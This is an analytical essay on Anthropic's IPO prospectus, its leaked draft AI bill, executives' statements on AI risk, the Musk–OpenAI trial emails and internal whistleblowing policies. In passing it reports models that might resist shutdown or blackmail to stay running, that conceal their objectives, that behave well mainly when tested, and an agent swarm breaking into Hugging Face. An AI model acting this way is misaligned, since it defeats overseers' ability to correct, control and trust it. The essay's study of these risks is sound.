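Anthropic made its prospectus, the Form S-1, public on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company planned to list on Nasdaq under the ticker "ANT". Of the document's 335 pages, 93 cover risk factors, the dangers to the business that a company must describe to investors. An earlier version that leaked in September had 80 pages of risks out of 261, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The section grew by 13 pages between the two versions, but its share of the document fell from about 31% to 28%. For SpaceX, the figure was 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

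Anthropic hedges the passage on extinction in several ways. It presents the danger as a concern that people have raised. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays reporting by Politico, names those people as researchers and policymakers, and Nolan adds that the company acknowledges the same concern "within our organization". The concern is that advanced AI systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run them without enough safeguards. According to the passage, the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise the systems, or if the systems are copied or operate "with a high degree of autonomy". The last condition is hardly remote, since Anthropic says elsewhere in the document that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including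 its safety research.

The essay and the prospectus also describe harm to different parties. In the essay, a runaway swarm harms everyone who uses the internet. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models might improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, resulting in safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". The prospectus focuses on the business because risk factors tell investors about risks to their investment. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about risks to everyone else. He wants a second prospectus for the public, which securities law does not require.

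Anthropic also told investors that its own outspokenness could cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. According to Newsbeast, this might take the form of investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect staff. The same article reports that the company said its executives' positions, values and statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the filing's risk factors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that failing to take a position on political and social issues could hurt it.

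Anthropic had reason to expect political trouble. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute began over how the military could use the models, so it is only indirect evidence of the consequences an executive faces for warning about extinction.

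### Did the company play the danger down?

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats getting AI to do what people intend as a mostly ordinary problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it understated both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

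He also interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had doubted whether anyone should pursue it. A company could hold both positions if it feared recursive self-improvement but expected to be ruined if it alone held back, which would explain why Amodei wants everyone to slow down together. But an investor who read only the prospectus would learn much more about the risks of falling behind than about the reasons to wait.

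Nolan, however, called Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors models might "resist shutdown" or turn to blackmail to stay running. Anthropic also warned that flaws passed from one generation of models to the next might be "difficult to detect or remediate". It said its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline. It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

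The sentence on extinction is mild compared with the public statements of Anthropic's own researchers, but the admissions about models are highly unusual compared with other companies' prospectuses. An investor who read those admissions could not say that the company had hidden the problem.

The length of the section is much weaker evidence. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warnings also protect a company when shareholders sue. A false reassurance is riskier for a company in a prospectus than in an interview, but a warning is less risky there, because lawyers want it included. The website The State of AI was therefore only half right when it argued, before the filing, that Anthropic could discuss extinction with little consequence until it had to put its beliefs in a document that officers and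 directors sign. A company that privately thought the danger was fanciful might well have listed it too. The specific admissions about concealment and measurement are better evidence, since Anthropic could only have drawn them from experience with its own models.

### The draft bill

The third audience was a small group of congressional offices. The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that Politico had obtained a draft federal bill Anthropic had been showing them, and that the company confirmed on Friday 16 October that it was circulating the text.

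The bill would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the companies, which could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* sets out how the government could stop a model:

- There must be a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.
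- The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
- An evaluator who finds such a danger must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- The department must then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency may suspend one on its own.

The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act.

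Amodei's botnet would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is hundreds of times the threshold, and a swarm beyond its developer's control is the kind of cause that qualifies. But Amodei was describing something that might happen in 6 to 12 months, and a judge could easily find that this was not yet imminent. The swarm might already be out of control by the time the danger counted as imminent.

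Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, similarly doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending" under the bill. The Commerce Secretary would have to explain how and when the model could cause the harm, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the government's view, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

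Wiblin objects most strongly to how the leaked draft treats the states. One clause lists states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Because of a drafting error, the clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that removes state powers, so as written the states would keep this power. Wiblin sees no reason to include the clause unless Anthropic meant to take the power away. If the states lost it, and California's whole government thought a model might kill everyone in the state, California could only hope that the Commerce Secretary would go to court to stop it. Wiblin finds this strange coming from a company whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 25%.

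Other critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House that would give the government broader power to stop dangerous models. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought passing Anthropic's bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI regulation, called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information. But he found its emergency powers significantly weaker than FRONTIER's and criticised the lack of government licensing for evaluators.

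### Anthropic's defence and promised revisions

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned a framework Anthropic had published in June into legislative language, and did not include everything the company wanted in law. He said some ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. He also pointed out that the draft already went further than a ban on release, because a court could also halt a company's internal use of a model. Mowshowitz, otherwise scathing, agreed that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals.

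Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He did not say how the company would lower it. He defended the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people as copied from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. The comparison makes the draft look better than it is, because the California law, SB 53, uses those numbers to define which dangers a company must plan for, whereas Anthropic's bill would use them to decide when the government may step in.

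His firmest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state regulation untouched. Anthropic was also considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. In the coming months, it would explore how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

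Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the episode better but blamed communication. Wiblin was not satisfied, because he thought the disagreement was about substance. A state can require a kill switch but cannot order anyone to use it, so Wiblin proposed letting state attorneys general petition the same court in Washington.

Amodei's November essay moved Anthropic's public position closer to the position he took in September. He proposed legislation based on five principles. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also cap the speed of development so that AI could not completely take over its own improvement, and slow progress across the industry. The leaked draft had no comparable limits on speed. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever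 believed that nobody could build AI safely.

### Comparing the statements

| Statement | Grammar | Subject | Probability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark on stage, September 2025 | A personal estimate | How "things" go | 25%, with no date | None attached |
| Essay, September 2026 | First person: "we must", "my worry" | AI companies, including Anthropic | "Could" happen within 6–12 months | Slow down; evaluators; agreements between companies and between countries |
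| Prospectus, October 2026 | Third person; a concern that others and some staff hold | Advanced AI systems, then Anthropic's business | None in the sentence on extinction | Testing and safeguards, with no guarantee that they will be enough |
| Draft bill, leaked October 2026 | Conditions that the government must prove | One dangerous model | Foreseeable and imminent | A judge's order, for 45 days at a time |

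Much of the variation comes from the legal form and the lawyers working within it. In September, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the law firm Wilson Sonsini would describe the risk of civilisation ending to Anthropic's investors. Lawyers had good reason to attribute warnings of the danger to researchers and policymakers, because anyone can verify that those people issued them, while a forecast in the company's own voice invites questions about its basis. Anthropic had to disclose the danger but not its chief executive's estimate of it, which had already been public for a year. The impersonal wording therefore reveals very little about what Amodei thinks.

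Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The bill's main ideas date from June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei says he became convinced of the need to slow down only "over the last few months". Comparing the documents by audience therefore also means comparing Anthropic's earlier positions with its later ones. But timing only partly excuses the company. As Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained, Anthropic was still pitching the June ideas after the summer's incidents.

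A harsher explanation, given the bill, is that Anthropic fears regulation more than catastrophe. Mowshowitz suspects the company's policy team of putting business interests first. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might also want to limit this particular government's power over it. The Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic, and in June export controls had forced it to cut off access to two of its models for more than two weeks. Despite his criticism, Wiblin says he understands why Anthropic would not want to give the administration wide discretion.

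Distrust of the White House explains a high bar for the Commerce Secretary much better than it explains weakening California. Cimino's point about votes in Congress may explain the latter, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic made that concession reluctantly or welcomed it. The revised text should help them judge. If Anthropic lets state attorneys general go to court, it will have accepted a check that a hostile president does not control, at some risk to its business. Distrust will be much harder to believe as an explanation if Anthropic keeps the states out after critics have shown it an alternative.

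## Judging whether a public statement shows a private belief

Four documents from one company are weak evidence of what its chief executive believes. A longer record of statements supports a better guess, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has one of the longest. He wrote about the dangers of AI before he ran an AI company and has since discussed them with senators, reporters and television hosts. Elon Musk's lawsuit against him also made some of his private emails public.

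### Four comparisons

Before comparing anything, a listener has to settle which belief is in question. "AI could kill everyone", "this year's model is dangerous" and "criminals will misuse our product" are separate claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others. An executive who moves from one to another may seem to have changed his mind when he has only changed the subject. With the claim fixed, the listener can compare the statement with four things:

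- What the speaker said before holding the role, when he had less to sell. Old statements lose value with time, because people also change their minds honestly.
- Private documents that later came out. Their writer wasn't addressing the public, but he was usually addressing somebody, and he may have wanted something from that person.
- What colleagues report. They hear the speaker off stage, though some of them depend on him and others have fallen out with him.
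- What the speaker did at a cost to himself. This is usually the best evidence and the hardest to find, and a costly act can have motives unrelated to the belief.

### How far one statement should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *B* be the proposition that an executive privately thinks the danger is serious, say at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and let *S* be what she said or did. The probability of *B* after hearing *S* is

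P(*B* | *S*) = P(*S* | *B*) P(*B*) / [P(*S* | *B*) P(*B*) + P(*S* | not *B*) P(not *B*)].

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the chief executive of Norhaven, the invented developer, believes AI could cause a catastrophe. The executive then warns of one in an interview. An executive who believed the warning would give such an interview with probability 0.6, and one who didn't would give it with probability 0.3, because a warning also attracts attention. The listener should then raise the estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%.

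She might instead resign over the danger and give up a fortune in shares. Hardly anyone would do this, whatever they believed, so the probabilities might be 0.02 for a believer and 0.002 for a non-believer. The listener should move to 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.001), or 91%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 2 for the interview and 10 for the resignation.

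On these numbers, an executive's decision to stay in her job is weak evidence that she doesn't truly fear AI, although people often say that executives who did would quit. Most executives who fear AI would also stay, so her staying lowers the listener's estimate of the probability that she fears it only from 50% to 49.5%. The argument works only if such executives are likely to resign. If half of them would, her staying would lower the estimate to about 33%.

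The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting point and on what a non-believer would do.

| Starting belief | Interview (0.6 and 0.3) | Interview when hype pays well (0.6 and 0.5) | Resignation (0.02 and 0.002) | Resignation with another likely motive (0.02 and 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 55% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 95% |

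A resignation is no better evidence of private belief than an interview if the person was feuding with the board or had a better offer from a rival. Two people who disagree about how much hype benefits a company can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same interview. Five independent warnings would raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 97% that the executive believes what they are saying, but five interviews on one publicity tour share a motive and count for little more than one. Even 99% confidence would concern only what the executive believes, which may be mistaken.

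### Altman's public record

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (February 2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a second part, he asked governments to regulate the technology and proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He was running the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

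Most of Altman's later remarks appear in a list of executives' statements compiled by the journalist Garrison Lovely. In June 2015 Altman said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce AI risk, quotes him as saying AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world, which sounds much more like a joke. In January 2023 he described his worst case as "lights out for all of us".

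On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence aloud and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman's answer was about jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, objected that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He also urged the senators to create federal licensing and require external audits.

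Lovely treats Altman's omission of the word "extinction" as a sign that he had changed what he said in public. The omission is weak evidence of that, because two weeks later Altman signed a public statement about "the risk of extinction from AI". He seems to have avoided the word on one occasion without hiding the belief.

Altman's later softening is much clearer. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. On a panel the same month, he said current models didn't need heavy regulation. His essay *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) names only one risk, changes to employment. That December he predicted that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that roughly matches people across all kinds of tasks), would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Lovely notes that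 OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would end Microsoft's access to its technology under their contract.

Altman's policy position changed even more than his tone. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, two years after asking the Senate for licensing. The following month, in another essay on superintelligence, he wrote that he expected living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable" (Jackson, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*). In September 2026 he and other OpenAI leaders warned, in Axios' summary, that AI was speeding into a scary and uncontrollable phase.

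Altman's warnings could have faded and then returned because he honestly changed his mind. Until 2025 the models mostly did what users wanted, which may have reassured him, but in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Incentives could also explain the change, since he sounded calmest while OpenAI was turning itself into a more conventional business and trying to avoid strict rules. The theory that his warnings are advertising fits less well, because OpenAI wanted customers and investors throughout, so that motive can't explain the change.

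Altman's financial sacrifices are weak evidence of what he privately believes. He told the court in Musk's case that he had given $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started. He says he has only an indirect stake in OpenAI, through Y Combinator, so he gains less from a higher valuation than most founders would. That makes money a less likely motive for both his warnings and his reassurances, though he still has power and a reputation to protect. The delay to OpenAI's share listing, which he linked to worries about safety, might also be costly, but a company can postpone a listing for many reasons.

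### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). So the best evidence about private views of AI risk is in the emails rather than the testimony.

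Altman's public view on whether AI can be stopped matches the one he expressed privately. *OpenAI email archives*, a transcript of the disclosed messages on the forum LessWrong, begins with an email he sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, so someone other than Google should do it first. Eight years later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote publicly in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult".

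In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new lab. The Verge (2026) lists an exchange between them from that month as Exhibit No. 5. Altman was also considering a public letter about regulation. He advised releasing it once the lab was under way, with a line about the constraints the world needed, because more people might then support it. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman was clearly managing publicity, but people who sincerely hold a view also choose when to make it public.

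These emails are only slightly better evidence of Altman's private beliefs than a public statement would be, because he had a reason to express alarm to Musk. Musk had publicly called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman wanted his money and his name. But Altman published his blog post three months before the first of these emails, so he probably did not adopt the fear just to please Musk.

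An exchange from January 2016 shows how a public position can leave out a motive. While OpenAI was promising to share its research, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that as they got closer to building AI it would be "totally OK to not share the science", and that openness was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. The draft disclosed the belief, conceding that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but didn't mention recruitment.

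Brockman's private notes were more damaging. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2017 he asked himself what would take him "to $1B". That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterwards that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit if they changed course three months later. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that Brockman called the nonprofit mission "a lie", but leaves out the condition about changing course. The same article says readers can take the notes as private reflection or as evidence of planned deception. The quoted entries are about money and control and don't show whether Brockman feared AI.

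Several former colleagues testified about Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that former directors said they had removed him because of concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever, who had set out his complaints to the board in a memo, said he had thought about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

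All of these witnesses had clashed with Altman, and Musk's side had a rival business to promote. But if they were right, his statements depend more on his audience than on his beliefs. The ratio in Bayes' rule then falls towards 1, so his reassurances of 2024 lose as much weight as his warnings of 2015 and 2026. Their testimony gives no reason to assume that he believes the opposite of what he says.

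Musk testified to "extreme concerns" about AI, and the judge remarked, out of the jury's hearing, that he was creating a company "in the exact same space". Building AI is weak evidence of whether someone thinks it is dangerous, so the company does little to show that Musk was insincere. People who think AI is harmless may build it for profit, but people who think it is dangerous and unstoppable may also build it to keep it out of worse hands, as Altman had argued to Musk in 2015.

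On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) noted that an antitrust question remained open. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, no court has decided whether Altman and Brockman misled Musk, and the verdict does not prove that they were honest.

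### Executives who play the danger down

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have mostly reassured people, and their reassurances deserve the same scrutiny as Altman's warnings.

Zuckerberg's record is the most consistent. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and, with several of his researchers, tried to persuade him that fears of superintelligence made little sense. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. By April 2024 he was more careful and said only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to being an existential risk. What he said at a private dinner matches what he said in public, so he was probably sincere. He also had a business reason to say it, since Metz adds that he didn't want lawmakers to think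 companies like his would do harm.

Nadella told CBS in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that people should start with uses where humans are clearly in charge. Four months later he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, even quickly, because of the abundance it could bring to eight billion people. The two answers are compatible if he thinks companies can keep control of AI, but each heard alone would give a very different impression of how worried he is.

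Huang told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. In the same profile, he tells an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. He would have little reason to want that rule if he had no worries at all, so he may have meant only that present systems didn't worry him.

All these remarks date from 2024 or earlier, before the break-ins of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the three men think now. Silence can also mislead. Lovely relays reports from what he says are multiple independent sources that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has privately dismissed efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense". If the reports are right, Page says nothing because he doesn't mind that outcome.

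### What a signature shows

The statement Altman signed in May 2023 was a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, but Nadella did not.

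The sentence contains no probability, date or promise. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%. The signatories also gave up very little by signing. Their signatures are still good evidence that they did not think the idea absurd, and if any of them later claim that they always did, that will be hard to believe.

In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed another joint letter, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief. Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang are not on the published list. The signatories asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. They saw "a real possibility" that AI would weaken the knowledge barriers to obtaining biological weapons, but called the evidence on present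 threats mixed. The full text is in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

Signing reveals even less in this case. The proposed duties fall on DNA sellers, not AI companies, and the letter says that support "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, signed it. Because both he and Amodei could sign, a signature doesn't show whether the signer fears AI. The heads of several DNA companies also signed, even though they would bear the cost of the rules, but many large sellers already screen orders and would gain if their competitors had to do the same.

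The letter matches what AI leaders say in private about one danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that its writers privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a deadly pathogen made with AI's help. It adds that the leaders say this more carefully in public. This second-hand evidence has moderate value. It concerns people misusing AI, so it doesn't confirm that the same leaders expect AI itself to kill everyone.

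### Advertising, regulation or belief

Critics offer two commercial explanations for executives' warnings. The first is that a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps to sell it and raises the company's valuation. The second is that rules written in response to fear may burden small rivals more than the large companies that helped to draft them. Commercial motives could also explain reassurance, since a chief executive who calls the product safe protects its sales and keeps regulators away.

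The best-known reply to the advertising theory is Lovely's December 2024 essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He argues that if talk of extinction served big technology companies, their leaders would promote it the most. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, yet Musk was the only current leader of a large one to call AI an existential risk outright. Nvidia's value had risen about eightfold in two years while Huang compared AI to a microwave. Lovely adds that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill with binding safety rules, which would be odd if they wanted to frighten legislators into regulating them.

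A reader raised a serious objection to Lovely's argument, citing *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. Companies make money in different ways, so the same greed can lead them to say opposite things. OpenAI sells access to models it keeps closed. When it says that models above a certain size are too dangerous to release openly, it advertises their power and makes things harder for open competitors. GitHub, which depends on open software, lobbied to exempt open-source AI from regulation. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, stood to benefit from both arguments.

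If the motive is commercial, we should expect the differences Lovely found between companies. Meta gave its models away and Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so neither would gain from the fear that helps OpenAI. The fight over SB 1047 also fits this explanation, because a company can want rules in general and oppose any rule that would bind it now. Altman took roughly that position in 2023, in a conversation summarised by the software company Humanloop, which later removed the summary at OpenAI's request. He called for regulation of future models and thought it would be a mistake to regulate existing ones, but a person who sincerely feared only future models would say the same.

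Lovely's comparison therefore refutes the claim that the whole industry profits from fear, but not the narrower claim that OpenAI and Anthropic do. A simpler explanation for the difference between the companies is that people already worried about AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because of that worry, while Microsoft and Meta were large businesses long before the subject came up. Timing is better evidence against the commercial explanation, because in February 2015 Altman had no AI product to advertise and no rivals to burden.

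Belief and interest can also support each other. In the comments on the OpenAI emails, one reader argued that people tend to believe what suits them, and that Musk and Altman were probably confused rather than lying. Altman's first email to Musk fits this description. He concluded that nobody could stop AI, and therefore that he should build it. He may have been entirely sincere, but this conclusion also justified something he wanted to do. The four comparisons can expose lying but work badly when someone has persuaded himself.

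### Are senior people more worried?

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026, said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Samuel Marks, another of those researchers, said that concern generally rises with seniority. If both are right, executives understate their fear in their public warnings, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

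Others have heard similar things. An employee at a leading AI company told Lovely around the end of 2023 that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found genuine concern. Axios' reporters spoke to dozens of insiders over several months in 2026 and found them increasingly spooked. But these sources are mostly anonymous, and people who work together may learn from one another how worried they are supposed to sound.

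The charge that AI executives are out of touch doesn't contradict Marks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that protesters outside the courthouse in Oakland carried signs about out-of-touch billionaires. They meant that these men had lost contact with ordinary people whose lives AI is changing. A chief executive could be out of touch in that sense and still worry deeply about extinction. Testimony from an employee who had watched executives ignore test results would be much stronger evidence against Marks.

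Even if Marks is right about Anthropic, there are two possible reasons why senior staff are more worried. They may be more worried because they see unreleased models and incident reports, which would make their fear evidence about the danger. Or Anthropic's earliest employees may have joined out of worry and since been promoted, in which case the fear mostly reflects whom the company hired. An anonymous survey at several companies could help distinguish these explanations if it recorded each person's rank, joining date and access to unreleased models. If access to the models explained the worry better than joining date did, outsiders would have more reason to share it.

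## Raising a concern inside the company

Most insiders raise a concern inside the company before taking it anywhere else. According to *AI Companies*, an appeal from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, three-quarters of the people who won awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. When a concern is raised internally, a colleague can check the facts the same day, an executive can stop a launch, and the reporter usually doesn't have to break a confidentiality agreement. But the employer may learn who objects, and a company that wants to hide the problem gets time to do it.

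### Making the report

The product manager at Norhaven has found that its latest model went on sale two weeks before the promised outside tests began. She could mention this to her manager over lunch, but a written report will serve her better. It can be short:

> Norhaven put the model on sale on 4 March. The testers' contract, which I handled, gives 18 March as their first day. We promise on our website to have outside testing before every release. Who approved the exception, and will we hold the next model until it has had outside testing? Please reply by 10 April.

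Someone raising a concern should start with the facts and how she knows them. She should label anything she has only heard or inferred, because one wrong guess gives a reluctant reader an excuse to dismiss the rest. She should also leave company documents where they are. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, lists taking documents out of the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it.

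She then names the commitment, so that Norhaven has to account for its own promise, not just respond to her opinion. Her colleague, the researcher whose model behaves well mainly when it detects a test, has no broken rule to cite, so he has to describe the harm he expects and the decision he wants changed.

The best person to tell is the nearest one who can fix the problem and did not cause it. That may be her manager, unless he approved the early release, in which case she can go to the company's safety body. A hotline suits someone who fears her manager, but the company could still work out who reported the problem if only three people knew both dates. Company lawyers may be sympathetic, but they represent the company, not her. Going to the board makes most sense when the concern is about the chief executive, or when executives have refused to act on a serious danger.

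She asks for a reply by a specific date because otherwise she couldn't easily tell whether her concern was being ignored or handled slowly. The date should fall before the next irreversible step, which here is the next release.

Before sending the report, she should decide and write down what would make her go further. For example, she might resolve to seek advice on going outside the company if the next model also goes on sale untested, or if Norhaven tells customers that the tests came first. This is harder to decide later, because each new delay looks small beside the last one and loyalty gives her a reason to wait again. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) advises seeing an independent lawyer even earlier, before making any high-stakes internal report.

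### What the five companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's commitments on testing and safeguards. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic has unpublished policies for other misconduct.

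Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full policies. Outsiders have to rely on codes of conduct and on what the companies told the Future of Life Institute, which scores them in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the table, "no credit" means the company got zero points, either because it lacked the feature or because the institute found no information about it.

| Company | Who may use it | Anonymity | Who investigates | Whether the board hears | Protection from retaliation |
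|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services; more groups in the EU | Yes, with two-way messages through its Integrity Line | Compliance or another internal team for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns | Sometimes: the Audit Committee for serious misconduct, the Safety and Security Committee for some safety concerns | Promised for good-faith reports, internally or to authorities |
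| Anthropic | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Yes, through an outside provider, NAVEX | The Responsible Scaling Officer; the president if the report is about him (2025 version) | Reports about the scaling officer go to the president, who is a director; no credit for a separate channel for reports about executives | Promised for reports of RSP breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Google's employees and extended workforce | No credit for two-way anonymous contact | Internal staff whom the institute rated 8 out of 10 for impartiality | Full marks for a separate channel for reports about executives | Promised in Google's code of conduct |
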